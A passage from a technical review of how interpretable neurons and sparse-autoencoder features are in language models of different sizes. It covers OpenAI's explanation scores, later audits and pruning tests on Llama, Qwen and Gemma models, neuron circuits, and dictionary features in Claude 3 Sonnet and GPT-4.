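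The team also trained subject models with different activation functions, the rules that turn a neuron's weighted sum into its output. Some of these models had neurons that were easier to explain, which raised the scores. The low scores therefore came partly from how OpenAI had designed the models, and models with a different design might score higher at the same size.

### Are later layers to blame?

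OpenAI suggested that its technique may work poorly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, but this lowers their average only if difficulty depends on a layer's absolute number, and not on its relative position. Compare two imaginary models:

| How scores change with depth | Average with 12 layers | Average with 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
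| They fall evenly from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| They start at 0.30 and fall by 0.005 with each layer | 0.27 | 0.18 |

In the first case, the large model has more hard layers but also more easy ones. In the second, its first 12 layers score exactly as well as the small model's, and the other 36 lower the average. Comparing layers that have the same layer number in models of different sizes can therefore test OpenAI's suggestion.

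Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, provide some data for this. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers and scored them with one explainer (Mistral 7B) and one simulator (Llama 2 7B). These are the scores for four of the models:

| Layer | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 3-layer model | 6-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
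| 1 | 0.088 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| 2 | | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.052 |
| 3 | | | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 4 | | | | 0.006 |
| 5 | | | | 0.056 |
| 6 | | | | 0.069 |

If absolute depth determined difficulty, the scores in each row would be about equal, and they are not. But this is weak evidence, because the scores are so low that small disturbances matter. Switching the explainer to GPT-3.5, for example, raised the score of the 3-layer model's second layer from 0.008 to 0.031. The 6-layer model is also six times as wide as the others.

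In the last column, scores fall until the fourth layer and then rise again, which raises a more basic doubt. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where the average fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. Results for dictionary features in Google's Gemma 2 9B are also mixed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested descriptions of these features at five depths. Scores for how well the descriptions captured what activates a feature peaked 30% of the way through the model, dipped at the halfway point and then recovered. Scores for how well they captured the feature's effect on the output kept falling to the end. By contrast, Atkinson and Feucht describe work on the older model BERT in which a different score got worse in later layers.

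OpenAI's suggestion may still be right about the models it tested in 2023. If so, it would only show where the unclear neurons are. The fall in scores with size would still be real, because the extra layers are part of what makes those models larger.

### High scores that fail stricter tests

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. Each description had scored at least 0.8.

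First, they tested whether each neuron was active on everything its description covers and on nothing else. They had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large text collection for words that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them. The neurons responded to 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples that activated the neurons (the recall). GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and not on "Thursday" in another, and it also responded to "Philadelphia".

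The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions captured something real about these neurons. But the F1 score had a correlation of only 0.1 with the explanation score. This correlation probably understates the link, because all 300 neurons had explanation scores in the narrow range between 0.8 and 1.

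Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to the years 2000 to 2003, when it responds only to 2000. The five strongest excerpts will all contain "2000". The mistake can show up only if an excerpt contains one of the other years. If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in 10,000, the chance that five random excerpts include it is about 1 in 2,000.

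The second test measured how the neurons affect the model's answers. If a neuron represents years, changing its activity should change the model's answers about years. The researchers gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran these tests on groups of neurons described as responding to numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, changing the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as changing random ones, though numbers were the exception. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to produce the expected answer.

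Both tests cover only GPT-2 XL, so they cannot show whether descriptions get less accurate as models grow. But they are a reason not to treat the share of neurons scoring above 0.8 as the share that people understand.

### Unclear neuron or weak explainer?

A low score is also ambiguous. The neuron may have no simple description, the explainer may have failed to find one, or the simulator may have misapplied a good one. For example, the correct description of the money neuron is "amounts of money", but a weaker simulator might read this as being about payments and predict 0, 8, 4, 8 and 0 for the five words. The score would then be 0.53 instead of 0.98, though neither the neuron nor the description has changed.

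If larger models learn subtler patterns, an explainer of fixed skill will miss more of them, even if a careful person could still work them out. This could explain why scores fall as models grow.

Several experiments show how much the tools matter:

- **The prompt.** Lee and colleagues simplified the format in which the explainer sees the excerpts. On random neurons, this raised GPT-3.5's average from 0.096 to 0.125, slightly more than replacing it with GPT-4 under the original format (0.121). GPT-4 itself gained almost nothing.
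- **The simulator.** Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with GPT-4's original descriptions and excerpts. The average was 0.160 with GPT-4 as the simulator, 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.
- **Luck.** Choi and colleagues show five descriptions that one explainer wrote for the same Llama neuron. Four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, which had noticed that the active words contain the letters "ab", scored 0.86.

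Chen also found a problem with the score itself. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts for each neuron first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none anywhere else, without using the description, scores 0.227, which is better than GPT-4. Telling strong excerpts from random ones can therefore outscore GPT-4 without any information about which words activate the neuron. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order of the excerpts. The descriptions do matter, since Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among neurons.

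The score such a rule can get depends on how a neuron's activity is spread over the excerpts. If that spread changes as models grow, average scores could change even when the neurons are equally easy to understand. The forced-choice tests on vision models had the same weakness, because their baseline differed between models.

The choice of text can affect scores as much as the choice of tools. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored dictionary features from a small model, Pythia-160M, on four collections of text. The average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, a difference nearly as large as GPT-2 XL's average score. Scores for individual features were even less stable. Drawing a new random set of examples accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

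However, weak tools probably do not fully explain the low scores. Bills and colleagues also searched GPT-2 XL's activity for directions that are easy to explain. They started from a random direction, had the explainer describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activity better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The search favoured directions that are easy to describe, and these may not be important to how the model works. But the result shows that the tools could succeed in that layer, so at least part of the low score came from the neurons.

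One could separate the two causes by testing small and large subject models with increasingly strong explainers. If a weak explainer scores 0.20 on the small model and 0.10 on the large one, but a strong explainer scores 0.40 and 0.39, the large model's neurons were harder to explain only for the weak explainer. If the gap stays the same, the large model's neurons are probably harder to describe. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the 2023 experiments, the team changed the size of only one of the three models at a time, so the results cannot show whether the gap closes.

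Using the same explainer for every subject model may also bias the comparison. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B and its close variants were better than other models at explaining Llama 3.1 8B's dictionary features. Those explainers worked from the model's internal activity, so the result may not apply to explainers that only read text. If it does, a fixed explainer would produce higher scores for the subject models that most resemble it.

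### Llama's neurons with better tools

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce repeated the exercise on all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed most steps of the method.

A neuron's activation is never far below zero in GPT-2 XL, but in Llama it is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. The researchers therefore described each Llama neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron is most positive on mentions of the east and most negative on places on the west coast of the United States, so a description based only on its highest activations would miss its response to the west coast.

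They also trained both the explainer and the simulator. To train the explainer, they had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, kept the highest-scoring description of each neuron, and trained GPT-4o-mini further to produce descriptions like these. The improved explainer then wrote 25 descriptions for every neuron, and they again kept the best one. For the simulator, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly. The whole procedure cost about 4.6 cents per neuron.

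On 100 random neurons, they compared the results with descriptions by a human expert, who could revise each one after seeing its score:

| | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained simulator (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Untrained simulator (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The first row may overstate the quality of the automated descriptions, because the simulator was trained on descriptions of the same kind. Choi and colleagues warn that it could have learned links between wording and neuron activity that mean nothing to a reader. The automated descriptions still scored higher with the untrained simulator, which avoids this problem.

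All four figures are more than twice GPT-2 XL's average of 0.15, although Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters, so large models do not always have low averages. The comparison does not show that the larger model has clearer neurons, because the tools, training data and architecture also differ. The mix of excerpts changed too, from five strong and five random to 20 strong and five random.

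In Llama's layers 14 to 18, 30 and 31, the scores form two separate groups, one high and one low. The average for such a layer describes few of its neurons well, and it could fall because the low group grows, even if the high-scoring neurons stay as easy to explain as before.

Choi and colleagues scored mostly strong activations, so their results don't show how well the descriptions fit weaker ones. They noticed that some neurons with descriptions about the Bible were active on unrelated text. More recent work has tried to improve explanations of such neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, describes an explainer designed for polysemantic neurons, but still measures success by the correlation between simulated and real activity.

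### One explainer, several sizes

No study seems to have used explanation scores to compare neurons in modern language models of different sizes while holding the tools, training data and architecture fixed. Bai and Ma's experiment comes closest, but its largest model has less than a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They scored each model on the usual mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, and on random excerpts alone. They also used a method from Anthropic that uses eight-token excerpts covering a wider range of activation levels.

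| Layers | Parameters | Strong and random excerpts | Random excerpts only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 million | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 6.8 million | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 7.0 million | 0.036 | 0.014 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 81 million | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| 12 | 124 million | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.087 |

Bai and Ma conclude that there is no consistent trend with size. The table supports this, but it also allows two comparisons in which width is constant. Among the three smallest models, scores fall as layers are added. Between the two largest, doubling the number of layers made little difference, although the 12-layer model trained on 60% more text. The drop in scores from extra layers, if it is real, therefore appears only in the smallest models.

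The scores are also so low that the simulator could hide a trend. When Bai and Ma replaced the 7-billion-parameter simulator with a 70-billion-parameter one, the 1-layer model's score rose from 0.090 to 0.134 (with GPT-3.5 as the explainer), an increase almost as large as the range of the third column.

Longer training did not make neurons harder to explain in their experiments. They tested an architecture they designed to keep activity sparse, and its neurons scored higher after 158 billion tokens of training than after 79 billion.

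*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests the effect of width more directly. It used a score based on classification accuracy, of the kind that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, on which guessing would score 0.5. Among ordinary models trained for the experiment, the average over 100 neurons was 0.565 for the narrowest, 0.605 for one four times as wide and 0.667 for one 32 times as wide. Extra width went with somewhat clearer neurons, the opposite of the 2023 trend across whole models. Design mattered more than width, as a model as wide as the widest of these, but built to keep only its strongest activations, scored 0.866.

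## Audits and pruning tests of neurons in recent language models

In 2026, several groups turned from predicting when a neuron is active to asking what it adds to the model's computation once it is.

The answers can differ because of how neurons in recent models work. A neuron in GPT-2 computes one weighted sum, but a neuron in Llama or Qwen computes two, a gate *g* and a value *u*. Its activation is

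*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*,  where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + *e*^(−*g*))

SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. If *g* is 3 and *u* is −2, the activation *a* is about −5.7. If *g* is −3 instead, *a* is only about 0.3. The neuron then adds *a* × *w* to the token's list of numbers, where *w* is the neuron's fixed output vector.

A strongly negative activation therefore has a strong effect in the direction opposite to *w*. The Llama neuron that promotes "John" in texts about a password cracker and a Gospel works this way. According to Shone and Dunlap, its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so −*w* promotes "John". Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

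### Tracing a verb to 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons, called a circuit, that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the verb form that agrees with its subject. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like", and "The athlete that the manager" with "likes".

They estimated how much each unit affects the choice, kept the units with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activation. If *m* is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

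(*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with nothing intact) / (*m* with everything intact − *m* with nothing intact)

Suppose the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 0 when every unit is held at its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit can vary. The faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which holding only the circuit's units at their averages should remove the preference.

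In a model with 458,752 neurons, about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. Circuits made of SAE features needed about as many units.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAEs, partly because they measured the output of the MLP block instead of individual neurons. That output adds together the contributions of all the block's neurons. Nothing in the architecture favors aligning a concept with a single number in the output, and circuits built from those numbers needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap.

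This removes one reason for preferring dictionary features, and neurons also leave no reconstruction error. But singular versus plural is about as simple a distinction as a model has to make, and a small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the neurons in such circuits can be understood. On questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state. Changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

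### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata went further and estimated what share of a large model's neurons people can understand. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, he put the shares at:

- about 90% of neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% with two related jobs
- about 2% to 4% not yet understood

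He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and roughly similar results for ordinary and mixture-of-experts models. If that is right, the share of understandable neurons is high and changes little with size, but the number of poles that nobody understands yet still grows. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2% to 4% of those would be 40,000 to 80,000.

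By his most generous measure, the 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The tools, the architecture and the way of counting also changed, so the jump to 90% is not evidence that growth made neurons easier to understand.

Cammarata offers the 90% figure only as a broad pointer to what kind of network this is, and he included it because early reviewers of his essay felt lost without a number. The figure depends on how deep in the network one looks and on how many weak activations one counts. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether each neuron has one function or several is a matter of taste, though its weaker responses are related to its main one.

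The Titanic neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but closer inspection showed that it was often active because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool missed this because it evaluated each activation using only the preceding text. Errors like this make neurons look more polysemantic than they are.

Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the poles in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations, but he warns that the samples were relatively small. In a sample of 100, for example, a count of 97 would be compatible with a true share of about 92% to 99%. A bigger worry is that the audit relies on judgements about whether a neuron's responses belong together. In the human tests of vision models, people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though these were among the hardest to locate or describe. An audit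 is more convincing if its descriptions also pass tests that they could fail.

Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability startup. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore gains if people believe the claim, which is a reason to want replications from outside the company.

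### Pruning, roles and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, with Cammarata as a co-author, followed his essay with more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert is a small MLP block. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token.

The researchers set out three ways in which neurons could have proved useless for understanding a model. A neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might take extreme values on texts that no short description covers, or its description might be too vague to predict its activity.

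The first test switched off weak activations. In each layer, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 most active and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With an increase of that size, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right word would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

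The pruning test left the shared expert fully switched on. inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group that repeated the test on other models, calculate that the pruned model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert's neurons are included. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is about 18%. By ranking all the neurons together, the group could reduce the share to 12% with the same loss. The model is still sparse when the shared expert is counted, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

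Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In the human tests of vision models, people's accuracy had already dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, which is well inside the range that matters in Qwen. So even if moderate activations hardly matter, people's failure to predict activations in those tests would be more than a small problem.

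To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it in a given text and how later neurons use its output. They then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One Colorado neuron, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

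Grouping by function makes neurons look simpler than grouping by topic would, because two seemingly unrelated subjects can count as one mode. This is sensible for studying how the model works, but it means that counts of modes cannot be compared with older counts of polysemantic neurons to measure progress.

The last tests checked the descriptions. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description of it, which another model then used in three ways:

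- **Detection.** The second model judged whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
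- **Writing.** It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is easy when the comparison passages are random. The description "American states" would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one, even if the neuron ignores Utah. A much better test would be whether the description can tell passages about Colorado from passages about Utah. Many of GPT-4's high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons failed a test of this kind.

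The simulation result is stronger evidence because it depends on how the neuron affects the output. Suppose switching a neuron off raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible substitute would bring it back down to 2.02. The recoverable loss is then 0.08, and a description that recovers 73% of it lowers the loss to about 2.04. However, the 73% figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

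All these results also depend on the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one aim of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The reply suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. A description of a neuron for Colorado may be easy to write and still not meet that standard.

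### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in an Anthropic fellowship programme, addressed three older objections to studying neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that a model represents concepts differently from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

On the first objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This figure cannot be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because he counted poles and they counted occasions on which a neuron fired. A neuron that contributed one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes would not have a single job, but it would pass their test every time as long as it never contributed both together.

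To address the second objection, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Larger models usually have more layers, so if outputs meant something different in each layer, someone studying a larger model would have more sets of meanings to learn.

The third objection was partly correct. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model retrieves it.

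In their second article, Shone and Dunlap tested whether this kind of understanding is useful. They had a Claude agent or a simple search program pick neurons using the texts that activate them, their automated descriptions and their contributions to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Choosing neurons by their descriptions would not have worked if the descriptions were mostly wrong. But detecting harmful text requires only a few good neurons, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

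### Pruning across 23 models

None of the studies described so far systematically compares models of different sizes, but inneratom-ai did this for sparsity. They ran their pruning test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, including six mixture-of-experts models, and used Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as the limit.

The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, also appeared in the other three families of ordinary models:

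| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Overall rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 58% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 49% |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 35% |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 18% |

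The last column is a calculation from the others, which makes families with different size ranges easier to compare.

The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.33 million, which is 36 times as many. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed is the total multiplied by the share, so it grows by

36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

The number of neurons needed would have stayed at 14,000 only if their share of the total had fallen to about 1%. Between the smallest and largest models in the family, the number needed rose by an average of about 79% with each doubling of the total.

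Factors other than size also affect how many neurons a model needs per token. Granite's 8-billion-parameter model needs about 60% more than OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model, a much bigger difference than their sizes would suggest.

The limit inneratom-ai set, a 2.9% rise in loss, also puts larger models at a disadvantage. They usually start with a lower loss, so the limit allows them a smaller absolute increase: 0.058 at a loss of 2.0, compared with 0.087 at 3.0. With a fixed absolute limit, the share would probably fall faster with size and the number would rise more slowly.

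Pruning measures sparsity, not how well people can understand neurons, so these results neither support nor undermine the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job. In a separate test of that claim, inneratom-ai plan to label neurons.

The 286,000 neurons far exceed the 200 that Arora and colleagues needed for a verb, in large part because the two tests preserve different behavior. Arora and colleagues held the other neurons at their average for similar sentences, so those 200 only had to account for the difference between singular and plural. The pruning test sets the other neurons to zero and is meant to preserve the model's prediction of every next word. An auditor with a narrow question may need to read only a few hundred neurons even in a large model, but someone looking for anything unexpected cannot narrow the search this way.

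Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, because each neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, and a neuron that receives mostly computer code can rarely respond to anything else. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering program instead of the router, neurons in two such models looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent clarity in those models came from the sorting. The same may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai has not run this check on it.

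### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew criticism within weeks. MIT Technology Review collected some of it in an article on 19 October 2026, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who thinks people understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside top models, says the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but says it doesn't change the overall picture of interpretability much.

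These comments came before the November studies, which partly answer Potts's first point. The pruning, simulation and steering results are measurements, and some come from outside Goodfire. None tests the 90% figure, though, and the evidence for models with trillions of parameters is still mostly Cammarata's own report.

Nanda's reaction also reflects a wider disagreement about what the field should try to do. Ten months earlier, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems directly. Someone with that aim would welcome clearer neurons if they improved monitors or audits, but so far they have usually been worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

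Hilton's objection is the hardest to answer with evidence about single neurons. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### More than one group can do the job

One of the essay's demonstrations involves a combination of neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

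Yavuz (2026) asked how much such a demonstration proves in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* He worked with smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test every one. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute the result.

Yavuz's first experiment shows how a group of neurons can seem to hold knowledge that it may not have. He tested Qwen3-0.6B on choosing which of two cities is a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on questions about other countries, the answer hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so setting them to zero had removed a constant signal.

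The same problem could affect pruning counts. Some of the neurons that a model must keep may supply a steady background signal that has little to do with the text being processed. Replacing the pruned neurons with their average values, as Arora and colleagues did, would show how many of the 286,000 neurons do this.

The second experiment used questions with two steps, like the one about *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the full question. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters then began their answer with the result of the first step, such as "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect. Values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption that did not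 depend on Simba.

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma 3 1B and 8 in Llama 3.2 1B. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Someone who could describe every neuron in one of these subsets might wrongly conclude that they had found the only mechanism.

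Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where its preference was weak and in 4 of 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. Larger models might have fewer alternatives if they are more confident about the same questions, or more because they have more neurons. Running the same questions through several sizes of one model family would be an easy way to find out.

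## Dictionary features in language models of different sizes

Many researchers turned to dictionary features because neurons in language models seemed so hard to understand, though some returned to neurons in 2026. If superposition made neurons hard to understand, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a large enough dictionary should find clear units in a model of any size. Researchers can test this by training a bigger dictionary on the same model or by applying the method to a bigger model, but they have measured the effect of dictionary size much more often.

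### A model with one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each unit, he saw examples from 11 bands of activity between zero and the maximum, because a polysemantic neuron can look clear if one sees only its strongest examples. His ratings reflected how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the unit's activity and its effect on the output. The team considered anything rated above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median band of a feature scored 12.

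An automated test supported the same conclusion. A language model read a description of each unit and judged whether the unit makes particular output tokens more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results come from samples of ordinary features, although the team excluded 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) because they were never or almost never active. Other results, which illustrate how clear a feature can be, come from features for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The researchers chose these because a program could check them. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises to 98% when the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% when it is barely active.

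The ratings are good evidence that features were clearer than neurons in this model, but they come from one person who worked on the project. A one-layer model also probably has fewer concepts to find than a large one.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

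To measure clarity, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict their activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. The features were also more specific, meaning that the text activating them fitted their descriptions more closely. The researchers published these results as charts and did not repeat the blind human ratings. They had also changed the judge and the part of the network under study, so the results do not show whether Sonnet's features are clearer or less clear than those of the one-layer model.

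One of the most famous examples is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Another feature responds to misspelled variables in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model reported an error in correct code. These examples show that a large model can have abstract features that people can name, but not how common such features are. The researchers also had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature is active when its concept appears.

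Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their sparse autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" measured how easy features are to explain, but only in GPT-2 small. It used a program that describes each feature as a set of short token patterns. For GPT-4, it tested whether single features could separate labelled categories, such as positive and negative reviews. They did so better than the raw numbers in the residual stream. This shows that the dictionary contains some concepts people expect, but it doesn't show that a typical feature is easy to understand.

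Their impression was that most features in GPT-2 small seemed understandable even on randomly chosen activations, while many of those they saw in GPT-4 were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They thought that larger dictionaries and longer training might solve this problem. The features they found in GPT-4 also tended to be more complex, such as one for algebraic rings. None of the three projects measured how clear features were in models of different sizes under the same conditions.

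### What a bigger dictionary changes

Broad features can divide into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

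The feature for digits exists because of how the model divides text into tokens. Neighbouring digits become a single token, so a digit on its own cannot be followed by another digit token. The model can use this to better predict the next token.

Splitting can make features harder to understand, since "base64" is a simpler idea than "base64 that encodes text", but it can also make them easier to understand. Small dictionaries contained odd features that responded to one token, such as "P" at the start of a word, in any context. In larger dictionaries, these split into features for "P" in particular contexts, each with its own effect on the next word. The researchers suspect that a small dictionary roughly summarizes a much larger set of features.

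In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bigger dictionaries also added concepts. For example, the two larger ones had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

Templeton and colleagues found a simple rule for which concepts get their own feature. They looked for features for the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. If *N* is the number of features that are ever active, a name has about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text is slightly below

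1 / *N*

About 65% of the largest dictionary's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features (*N*). A concept therefore has to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being represented by a feature. A dictionary would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

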